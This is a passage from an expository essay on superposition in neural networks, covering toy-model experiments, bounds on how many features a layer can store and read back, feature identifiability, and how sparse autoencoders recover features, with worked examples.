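A neuron can also look polysemantic because of the calculation it takes part in. Suppose a layer has to multiply two numbers, x and y. One method uses the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 and approximates the two squares with ReLU neurons that each take x + y or x − y as input. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would see neurons respond to both and might call them polysemantic. But the layer has more than two neurons and only two quantities to represent, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the mixed responses.

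Finally, some information may not lie along directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites small trained models that arrange their inputs on circles and lattices. A neuron that helps represent such a shape will usually respond to several of its points. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), scaling up the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 can change what later layers represent, which should not happen if a larger activation only meant more of the same features. In theory, one can also set a network's weights by hand so that it stores arbitrary binary codes, much like the dense code for coloured shapes. These constructions typically need extremely large or small weights, so training is unlikely to produce them.

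### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have long known of cells that respond to combinations of properties, such as which picture an animal has seen and what it has to do next. They call this mixed selectivity and have found many such cells in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and flexible behaviour.

Mixing of this kind can help with computation. Hinton and colleagues gave an example with three-letter strings made of w or l, then i or e, then g or f. Wig and leg are words, while weg, lig and everything that ends in f are not. If the network has one unit for each letter in each position, no threshold on a weighted sum of these units can separate words from non-words. Wig and leg together use the same letters as weg and lig, so the two pairs have the same total sum. If both words are above the threshold, at least one of the non-words must be too. Adding a unit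 for "wi" and another for "le" makes the separation possible.

The "wi" unit depends on two properties because the task depends on both. It also represents something that the letter units could not, so the mixing adds dimensions to the code, whereas superposition fits more features into the dimensions a code already has. Cells with mixed selectivity are therefore not in themselves evidence that the brain has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

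Deciding whether a cell has one meaning or several is no easier in brains. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" is a human brain cell known for responding to pictures of the actress. It also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. Ivanitskiy and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons represent several concepts at once. But one could also describe the cell as representing a single concept, *Friends*, much as Cammarata describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes.

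### What is left of step 3

People can read both binary numbers and the rotated code, so a distributed code or polysemantic neurons do not show that a network is unreadable. Which method would work depends on why the neurons are polysemantic. If a layer has rotated a code in which each feature had its own axis, a researcher only has to find the rotation that restores those axes. If there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. The researcher then has to look for a larger set of overlapping directions and a decoder that can separate the features, without knowing in advance how many features there are.

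## When networks store more features than they have dimensions

According to steps 1 and 2 of the argument, capable networks need more features than a layer has dimensions, so training packs the features into overlapping directions. Researchers can choose the features in small networks and watch what training does with them. The evidence is less direct in language models because nobody has a list of their features.

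### Compressing features that researchers chose

Elhage and colleagues built the standard experiment in 2022. They imagined a large network with one neuron per feature and asked whether a smaller layer could store its activations and recover them. Each artificial input is a list of d feature values, each of which is a random number between 0 and 1 with probability p and zero otherwise. Some features also matter more than others, just as a floppy-ear detector matters a lot in a network that classifies dog breeds.

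The network has two steps:

h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights whose columns are the feature directions wᵢ, so the first line is the familiar sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The second line takes the dot product of h with each direction, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and replaces negative results with zero. Such a network is an autoencoder, because it tries to reproduce its own input. It is a "tied" one because it reads each feature along the same direction that it used to store it. Training minimises the average of

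Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

With 20 features, five dimensions and importances that fell by 30% from each feature to the next, a version without the ReLU always stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other 15. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, beginning with the less important ones, which it arranged in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A still smaller network, with five features and two dimensions, went through these stages:

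- When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest.
- When each was active 20% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs.
- When each was active 10% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues explain the difference between the two versions by splitting the loss into two parts. For the version without a ReLU, the loss behaves like

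Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wⱼ · wᵢ)².

The network's error has two parts. The first shrinks when the network stores a feature with a direction of length one, and the second comes from interference between features. Without a ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never reduces the total error. With a ReLU it can, because the ReLU removes negative interference whenever only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, though it slightly shrinks the true values. The rarer the features are, the more often at most one is active, and the less error interference adds.

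### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is the single neuron from Shi and colleagues that stores one feature as +1 and another as −1. The table lists its errors at p = 0.05, where ReLU(h) reads out the first feature and ReLU(−h) reads out the second.

| Features on | Probability | Neuron's value h | Readout | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
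| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The average error is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005, or 2p² in general. If the network instead gives the neuron to the first feature and always reports zero for the second, it makes an error of 1 whenever the second is on, so its average error is p = 0.05. That is ten times the error from sharing, and sharing remains better until p reaches one half. A network that drops the second feature could do slightly better by reporting that feature's average value instead of zero. This lowers its average error to p(1 − p) = 0.0475 and moves the break-even point to p = 1/3.

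At this p, the ReLU readout explains about 95% of each feature's variance, while a linear readout can explain at most half. The linear readout falls short because both features contribute equally to the variation in h, and a weighted sum can't separate their contributions. The best linear estimate of the first feature is 0.05 + h/2, which gives 0.55 when only the first feature is on and −0.45 when only the second is. The linear readout's total error on the two features is 0.0475, the same as if the dimension stored only one feature and the other were estimated by its average, so sharing the dimension doesn't reduce the error of a linear readout.

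One way to test whether a network represents a property is to fit a weighted sum to its activations. Shi and colleagues point out that a low score on this test does not show that the network doesn't represent the property.

Whether two features should share a neuron also depends on their relative importance. Suppose errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first. The loss is then (1 + I)p² if the features share the neuron, Ip if the second is dropped, and p if the first is dropped. At p = 0.05, sharing gives the lowest loss as long as I is between 1/19 and 19. Below that range, it is better to store only the first feature, and above it, only the second. At p = 0.3 the range shrinks to between 0.43 and 2.3, and at p = 0.5 it disappears.

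Elhage and colleagues tested this with trained networks, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the features' activation frequency from 100% to 1%. For each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. They found the same three outcomes (a dropped feature, a shared dimension and a dedicated dimension), and the transitions between them were mostly abrupt. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case exactly, leaving out the bias. He found another outcome when both features are common and important: the network stores both along nearly the same direction, so it can't separate them.

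Researchers at Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere reproduced the basic results. The Redwood team also found that the boundaries between the outcomes look quite different with other threshold functions. Step 2 therefore holds in toy models only under certain conditions. A network with too few dimensions may drop features, depending on how rare they are, how much they matter and how the network can read them.

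### Fractions of a dimension

To see how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured a feature's share of a dimension by

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one. The sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a share of 1, and a feature that the network drops has a share of 0. In an opposite pair, each feature overlaps fully with its partner, so each gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, the dot products with the two other directions are −1/2, so each feature gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

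The shares did not spread evenly between 0 and 1. They clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with its top face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The networks had divided their dimensions into groups at right angles to each other, each containing one such shape, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its group. Several of the shapes are also solutions to the old physics problem of how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves as they repel one another.

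Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably partly a quirk of the toy model. Real features differ in frequency and importance, and many occur together. When the researchers made one feature of a pentagon more frequent, the others moved away from it. When they made features occur together, as fur and ears do in pictures of animals, the networks tended to put them at right angles. If there wasn't enough room for that, the networks put them side by side, and with even less room, they merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other.

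The merging complicates step 1, because the number of features in the network then depends on whether one counts fur and ears separately or counts only their blend. Training also may not find the best arrangement. Networks with a two-dimensional layer were so hard to train that Elhage and colleagues trained each one several times and kept the best result.

In other experiments, they also applied a ReLU to the stored activations, which makes individual neurons meaningful. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were common. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several features, and some networks had neurons of both kinds. This fits the mixture that Olah and colleagues saw in image networks, although a neuron can also come to represent several features by accident, even in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature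 its own.

Elhage and colleagues also found that the networks' vulnerability to small, deliberately harmful changes in their inputs more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to conclude that superposition explains the similar weakness of real networks, since other explanations exist.

### How many directions fit

A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If we choose two directions at random, their dot product is a sum of m small terms, about half of them negative, so most of the sum cancels. The probability that the dot product is further than ε from zero is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Among N random directions there are about N²/2 pairs, so we should expect every pair's dot product to be within ε of zero as long as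 N is below about e^(mε²/4).

For m = 4,096, this gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions when ε = 0.2, but only about 28,000 when ε = 0.1. For a fixed tolerance ε, doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions. Elhage and colleagues cite a related result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, as a reason to think that superposition is possible.

Small overlaps can still add up to a lot of interference. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give the lower bound

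Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m.

To prove this, we put all the dot products in a square table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to d. The table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along certain directions) also add up to d, and at most m of them are non-zero because the feature directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries, and is smallest, at d²/m, when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves d(d − m)/m as the smallest possible sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. The pentagon reaches this minimum, 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and so does the triangle, with 1.5.

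The bound implies that, on average, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least d/m − 1, which is about 243 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. The feature's own signal has size 1, but it can still be recovered when few features are active, because only active features interfere. If the overlaps are evenly spread with random signs and 20 other features are active at strength 1, the typical error is √(20/4,096), or about 0.07. If 1% of the features are active, which is 10,000 of them, the typical error is about 1.6, which is larger than the signal.

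This is why the exponential number of directions does not mean that a layer can store an exponential number of features. If each feature is active with a fixed probability p, adding features also adds active ones. Using a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, Elhage and colleagues conclude that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to m, though the proportion is larger when p is smaller. Consistent with this, doubling the dimensions in their experiments doubled the number of features that the networks learned. The result does not establish which readouts recover the features.

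### Capacity as a budget

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, which came out of the Redwood work, calls a feature's share of a dimension its capacity and shows that the capacities of all features add up to at most m. Features therefore compete for capacity, and training amounts to allocating the m units where they reduce the loss most.

The best way to divide capacity among features depends on how much the loss would fall if a given feature got slightly more. At the best allocation, this benefit is the same for all features that share dimensions, because otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce the loss. A feature whose benefit stays above this common level even at full capacity gets its own dimension, while one whose benefit is below it even at zero capacity gets none.

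The paper works this out exactly for a toy network whose neurons square their inputs. Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, which is the average of a feature's fourth power divided by the square of its average square. Kurtosis is high for quantities that are usually near zero and occasionally large. Features of middling importance share dimensions when their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then equally likely to be +1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so its kurtosis is above 3 when it is active less than a third of the time.

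Even in this model, a network with more useful features than dimensions does not have to overlap them, because the best solution drops the surplus when the features are dense. The paper's features are also independent, and the threshold of 3 is specific to its network and loss. But sparsity plays a similar role in the ReLU experiments, so its effect is less likely to be an accident of one design.

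### Evidence from language models

There are good reasons to expect step 1 to hold in language models. Elhage and colleagues observe that these models can produce facts about people with only modest public profiles, including several of the researchers, who presumably each appear less than once in a million tokens. If a model had a separate feature for each person, place and book it has facts about, it would have more features than the few thousand dimensions of its residual stream, and nearly all of them would be extremely sparse. But a model doesn't need a dedicated direction for each person, because it could represent someone as a combination of more general features, such as profession and nationality, just as eight neurons can represent 16 coloured shapes.

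In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing on seven models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether the input has some property. A sparse probe may use only a few neurons, and by varying this limit, the researchers estimated how many neurons a property is spread over. They did this for more than 100 properties in ten categories.

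In early layers, they found small combinations of neurons that jointly represented a property, although the individual neurons were polysemantic. In middle layers, some properties of the wider context each seemed to have a dedicated neuron. Larger models represented properties with fewer neurons on average, though this varied by property. One would expect this trend if a shortage of neurons contributes to polysemanticity, since larger models have more neurons.

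The study does not establish step 1, because a hundred properties would fit easily into layers with thousands of neurons. It shows that known properties are mixed across neurons, which could also happen without a shortage of dimensions. Probes also find only properties that someone thought to test, and a successful probe does not show that the model uses the property.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested whether superposition could produce a scaling law, the smooth curve along which loss falls as language models get larger and make better predictions. Liu, Liu and Gore modified the toy model of Elhage and colleagues so that some features were much more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a standard training term that shrinks weights. When they reversed it, pushing every feature's vector towards length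 one, the networks stored nearly all features.

When superposition was weak, the networks stored only the most frequent features, and the loss was roughly the combined frequency of the features they left out. How fast the loss fell as the networks grew therefore depended on the data. When superposition was strong, the loss was proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, so doubling m halved the loss. This happens because the squared overlap between feature directions in a crowded space is about 1/m. The relationship held for a wide range of feature frequencies, and failed only when frequencies fell very steeply from common to rare features. At the same size, networks with stronger superposition also had a lower loss.

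Liu and colleagues then compared this with four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A language model's last step scores every token by taking the dot product of the activation vector with a direction for that token, so more than 50,000 tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly 1/m. After they subtracted a part of the loss that does not depend on model size, the rest fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. They inferred a similar exponent, 0.88, from published results for the Chinchilla models.

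This is the best evidence here that large models use more directions than dimensions, but it comes from the output layer. Developers choose the vocabulary size, so overlap there is unavoidable unless the model gives many tokens no direction at all. That overlap is weak evidence about how many features the layers in between hold. The 1/m overlap is also a weak test of what training does, because directions chosen at random have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m, and the best possible arrangement of very many directions has almost the same value.

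The match in the exponent is more interesting, but other things could produce it. Larger models usually have more layers as well as more dimensions, and some of their improvement must come from the extra processing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the two sources of loss shrink at similar rates in practice, but they did not test this directly. They also did not study why language models end up with strong superposition without reversed weight decay. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements do not identify the mechanism behind the scaling law, and suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes with a model's width or its features' statistics.

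A direct test of step 1 would count a layer's features and compare the number with m. For this comparison, Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover to a given accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 would show that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In the one-neuron example, the packing degree is 2 when p is small and the decoder may use a ReLU. With a linear decoder and a tolerance below one half, it is 0, because the decoder can recover neither feature. To calculate it for a language model, researchers would first need to find the feature directions, so the count could be no more reliable than the method they used.

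## When a superposed code can be read back

Counting or reading the features in a layer requires a procedure for extracting their values from the activation vector. According to step 4 of the argument, people cannot have one. But in small networks, features overlap mainly when they are rarely active, which also makes them easier to recover, because only active features interfere.

### Three directions at 120 degrees

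The two-neuron layer with three directions at 120 degrees shows how far this goes. Call the strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, and suppose that none is ever negative. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −1/2, so the dot product of the activation vector with the first direction is

g₁ = f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2,

and g₂ and g₃ follow the same pattern. When only one feature is active, the other two dot products are negative, so a ReLU recovers the strength exactly, whatever it is.

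With two features active at strength 4, the dot products are 2, 2 and −4, so the ReLU readout halves both strengths, but the activation vector still determines the right answer. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the vector unchanged, and no other change to the strengths does. If at least one feature is off, the right list of strengths is therefore the one whose smallest entry is zero. A readout can calculate it as

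f̂ᵢ = ⅔ (gᵢ − min(g₁, g₂, g₃)),

which turns 2, 2 and −4 into 4, 4 and 0. Taking the minimum requires more computation than a single ReLU step.

Even this readout fails when all three features are active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The ReLU readout returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The readout with the minimum returns 0.4, 0.2 and 0, each 0.3 too low, because these strengths produce the same activation vector as the true ones. Three equal strengths cancel completely, so no readout can distinguish them from an input with no active features.

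How often each readout fails depends on sparsity. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, the ReLU readout is wrong on about 0.7% of inputs and the readout with the minimum is wrong on one in 8,000. If each feature is active half the time, the error rates are 50% and 12.5%, respectively.

However, superposition can lower a network's loss even when the features can't be read back accurately. In the one-neuron code that stores two features as +1 and −1, sharing the neuron lowers the loss until p reaches 1/3, where the ReLU readout explains only half of each feature's variance. A network with too few dimensions may therefore store some features that neither people nor its own later layers can recover well.

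### How many dimensions a readout needs

Compressed sensing, which Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others developed in the 2000s, extends this kind of recovery to large codes. The readout solves a small optimisation problem for each activation vector h. Among all the lists of strengths that would produce h, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values:

f̂ = argmin ‖f′‖₁ subject to Wf′ = h.

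Searching directly for the list with the fewest active features is impractical, since there are more than 10⁵³ ways to choose ten features out of a million. Minimising the sum is tractable and, for suitable directions, gives the same answer. If m is about k log(d/k), some sets of d directions allow this readout to recover the strengths exactly on every input with at most k active features.

To recover every list with at most k active features, W must not map two of them to the same vector. The difference between two such lists has at most 2k non-zero entries, so W must not map any non-zero list that sparse to zero. The usual guarantee requires slightly more, that W roughly preserve the length of every list that sparse. Random directions meet this condition with high probability. The triangle does not meet it for k = 2, because the first two directions add up to the reverse of the third. The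 strengths (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) therefore produce the same vector, and recovery worked above only because we ruled out negative strengths.

A linear readout is much simpler. It has one fixed probe direction for each feature and estimates the feature's strength with a single dot product. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied how many dimensions it needs to estimate every feature's strength to within ε whenever at most k features are active, each with a strength between −1 and 1. They proved that a multiple of k² log d is enough and a multiple of (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary, so the requirement grows almost as fast as k².

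The square comes from the worst case, in which all k active features push an estimate in the same direction. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap must be below about ε/k. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√m, so m must grow with k².

To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues had to rule out cleverer arrangements. They used the d × d table of dot products between every probe and every feature direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most m. Noga Alon showed that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If m is too small, every sizeable block of the table therefore contains a large off-diagonal entry. A theorem about graphs then implies that some probe overlaps strongly with at least 2k features. At least k of these shift its estimate in the same direction,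 so an input that activates those k features breaks the error limit.

For a million features, natural logarithms and all constant factors left out, the formulas give:

| Readout | Formula | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation, sufficient | k log(d/k) | 115 | 920 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(d/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log d | 1,400 | 140,000 |

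*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the figures 920 and 20,000 to argue that a typical layer with 4,096 dimensions is wide enough for sparse optimisation but far too narrow for linear readouts. However, the numbers in the table leave out the constants, so they are not actual thresholds, and how fast they grow is more informative. Going from 10 to 100 active features multiplies the requirement for sparse optimisation by 8 and the lower bound for linear readouts by 40.

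Adding a bias and a ReLU after the dot product does not remove the quadratic growth, as Garg and colleagues showed for features that are either on or off. The ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if its output separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, the dot product already did. A related limit applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn a large set of directions. The usual SAE encoder reads activation vectors with one layer of weighted sums and a threshold function. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse input, even where compressed sensing can.

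These limits concern the worst input, which may be rare. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.12, so ten active features could in principle produce interference of about 1.2, more than a signal of size 1. The typical interference is only 0.05. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved results for both cases, using a ReLU readout of on/off features. The number of active features the readout can identify on every input grows at best as √m, which is 64 here. On almost all random inputs, the number grows as m/log d, or about 300. This again leaves out constants, and the directions must be spread out evenly. On average, then, a simple readout can come close to what sparse optimisation achieves, provided that features are active independently. Real features often occur together, which could make combinations with high interference more common.

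### Finding the directions

All of these results assume that the reader knows the directions. In a trained network, people have only the activation vectors and the weights, and must work out the directions from them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separate the question of whether the strengths are unique given the directions from the question of whether the data determine the directions.

In the triangle example, if only one feature is ever active, the activation vectors lie on three rays from the origin, and the rays are the feature directions. If two features can be active at once, the vectors fill the whole plane. Someone who knew the directions could still read every input perfectly, but exact reconstruction isn't enough to identify them. Turning all three directions by 40 degrees gives another triangle that also reproduces every activation vector exactly, with at most two features active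 and no negative strengths. The data can still favour the original triangle if single-feature inputs are common, because it needs only one feature to describe each of them and the turned triangle needs two.

Without an assumption of sparsity, the feature directions cannot be uniquely identified, because one can mix the features in endless ways and adjust the directions to compensate. With sparsity, mathematicians have proved that the directions are unique under certain conditions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove the broadest of the results covered here in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most k feature directions, that different sparse lists of strengths never produce nearly the same vector, and that the inputs include every combination of k features at many different strengths. Then no other set of directions can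 describe every input exactly with fewer than k active features, and no other set of the same size can do it with k. A set with fewer directions than the original would need at least 2k active features on some input. The theorem does not rule out larger sets that also need k.

They give the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree on its own and has to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would make the vocabulary no larger, and the lone tree would need only one word.

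Real data can't meet these conditions, since no collection of texts includes 10⁵³ combinations of features. Peng and colleagues therefore proved an approximate result, which mainly requires that for any two features, some inputs have one without the other. Dictionaries of increasing size should then recover a growing set of the most common features, if they use roughly the right sparsity. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, up to size 131,072. Most latents therefore fit the prediction, but the other 30% or so remain unexplained, and the matches don't show that the shared latents are properties the models use.

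Word embeddings offer an early case in which researchers could check the features they recovered. An embedding gives each word one vector, even if the word has several meanings. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2018), Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to split such vectors into sums of a few shared directions, which they called discourse atoms. Ivanitskiy and colleagues recount that the most important atoms in the vector for "tie" lie close to words about clothing and words about competition records. People already knew the senses of "tie", so they could judge whether the method had found them. Researchers have no comparable list of known features for a language model.

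Other work on word vectors gave similar results. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues in which precision on a test of interpretability rose from 46% for ordinary compressed vectors to 92% for sparse ones. But a word has only a few senses, whereas a layer of a language model may represent many properties of a long text at once.

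Klindt and colleagues combine several results to argue that people can read networks under certain conditions. Under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify inputs represents their underlying features linearly. If the features are sparse, sparse coding can recover them. Nobody knows the true features, so researchers then have to rely on measures of how interpretable the results are. As an example of linearity, Klindt and colleagues showed that an image network's activation vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of its vectors for pictures of each one alone. Ten further examples supported this. However, the linearity theorem assumes that training found the best possible solution and that every feature matters for the task, and nobody can confirm either assumption for a large model.

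Cui and colleagues proved that when features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once, the best SAE is unique and recovers them exactly. When features are less sparse, it generally does not. In one of their examples, true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 become 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature no longer looks strongest. The SAE has found the right directions, but the second and third features lie opposite each other and are both active, so they partly cancel, and no readout could restore their strengths from the activation vector. The example is therefore better evidence of lost information than of a weakness in SAEs.

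Shi and colleagues report that *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that the usual training objectives may not single out one set of directions and can cause known defects, such as latents that never activate. By contrast, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one variant of SAE training recovers all the features, even when there are more features than dimensions, if the data follow a particular statistical model. Whether a language model's activations fit that statistical model closely enough is an empirical question.

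Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data to test whether it is harder to find the feature directions or to read the code once the directions are known. When they supplied the true directions and solved the optimisation problem separately for each input, they recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tried, even for combinations that had not occurred in training. SAEs trained on the same kind of data learned substantially wrong directions, and a better readout for those directions did not raise recovery to the same level. An older dictionary learning method found better directions at small sizes but also failed when the number of features became large. In these tests, sparse codes were readable in principle but existing methods could not find the directions at scale, so the opacity is relative, since a better search method could remove it.

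### Later layers need the features too

Another argument against step 4 is that a feature can affect the output only if later layers respond to it. Those layers consist of weighted sums, threshold functions and attention, which people can calculate, so it must be possible to read out any feature that affects the output. People can also use much slower procedures than the network does, such as solving an optimisation problem for every activation vector.

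This is a good reason to reject the idea that the information is out of reach, but it doesn't show that anyone can list the features. Garg and colleagues observe that a layer computes only as many weighted sums as it has neurons. A layer with 16,384 neurons can't have a separate neuron for each of a million features, so most of its sums must combine several of them. A researcher who copies these sums gets the same mixtures that made individual neurons hard to interpret. If those mixtures are the properties that the network really uses, then the million separate features were the wrong list to look for.

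Later layers can also read a feature over several steps, as the readout with the minimum does for the triangle, so no single layer has to contain a clean copy of it. Shi and colleagues note that a layer can also use a feature without recovering its value accurately, for instance if it only has to push the output slightly towards one word.

The direction along which a network stores a feature may not be the best one for reading it. Suppose that a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). For a text with a cat strength of 3 and a happy strength of 5, the activation vector is (6, 4). Reading along the cat direction gives 6, twice the true value. Weighting the two coordinates by 1 and −0.75 instead gives exactly 3, because these weights cancel the contribution from "happy". Garg and colleagues proved that, in large codes, a feature's storage and reading directions can even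 be nearly perpendicular, although this is impossible if all these vectors have length close to one. Knowing the direction along which later layers read a feature therefore doesn't always reveal the direction along which earlier layers wrote it.

Training adjusted the later layers to the code, so they work without anyone having a list of the features. Researchers who want a list have to find the features themselves, and the later layers' weights help only to the extent that those weights separate one feature from the others.

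## Sparse autoencoders and the evidence that their features are readable

The main reply to step 4, in its strongest form, is that SAEs already recover features people can read. An SAE learns a large set of directions from a model's activation vectors, without being told which features to look for, and represents each vector using a few of them. People can describe what many of these directions respond to, and their descriptions predict when the directions will be active on new text. Pushing the activation vector along one of these directions changes the model's output in the way the description suggests. The method worked first on a layer of 512 neurons and, eight months later, on a commercial model. If SAEs can do this for most of what a network represents, step 4 is false.

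### How an activation vector becomes a short list

An SAE tries to reproduce activation vectors from the model under study. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation vector, and each unit of that layer is a latent, a candidate for a feature. Researchers leave the model's own weights alone, run the model on a large amount of text and train the SAE on the activation vectors. In the standard design, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the calculation has three steps:

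1. The encoder subtracts a constant vector b from the activation vector h, takes the dot product of the result with each latent's encoder weights, and adds a constant for each latent (its bias).
2. A ReLU turns each result into the latent's activation.
3. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by the latent's activation, adds up the products and adds b back.

As formulas, with E for the encoder weights, c for the biases, z for the latents' activations and D for the table whose columns are the directions:

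z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, adds up the latents' activations, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a wide hidden layer could reproduce the vector by using all its latents at once, and the result would be no easier to read than the vector. The directions have length one because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

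The earlier example of a two-dimensional layer shows the steps. The directions were (0.6, 0.8) for French, (−0.8, 0.6) for dogs and (1, 0) for cooking, and a French text that mentioned a dog had the activation vector (1.4, 5.2). Suppose an SAE has learned these three directions, uses them as its encoder weights, and has b equal to zero. The dot products are 5 for French, 2 for dogs and 1.4 for cooking, the last of which is entirely interference. If the biases are −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the ReLU returns 4.5, 1.5 and 0. The SAE has removed the false signal for cooking and turned the activation vector into a list with two nonzero entries, French at 4.5 and dogs at 1.5.

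The decoder then computes 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.5 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (1.5, 4.5), which is close to (1.4, 5.2). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.7² = 0.5. With λ = 1, the penalty is 6 and the loss is 6.5. The true strengths, 5 and 2, would give zero error but a penalty of 7, for a loss of 7, so training produces values that are too small, which researchers call shrinkage.

In a real SAE, the vector has thousands of entries and the dictionary (the full set of directions) may have millions of latents, of which perhaps a few hundred are active on a given token. The SAE outputs only a list of numbered latents with their strengths, so someone still has to work out what latent 3,450, for example, responds to.

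Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder over more powerful ways to find sparse codes because they could train it on billions of activation vectors and because it resembles the model's own layers. They worried that a stronger method could recover features that the model cannot use. But they let the encoder weights differ from the directions. When several latents had similar directions, their encoder weights tilted away from each other, which helped to tell the latents apart. This matches the theoretical result that the best direction for reading a feature is often not the one along which the network stores it.

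### What the variants change

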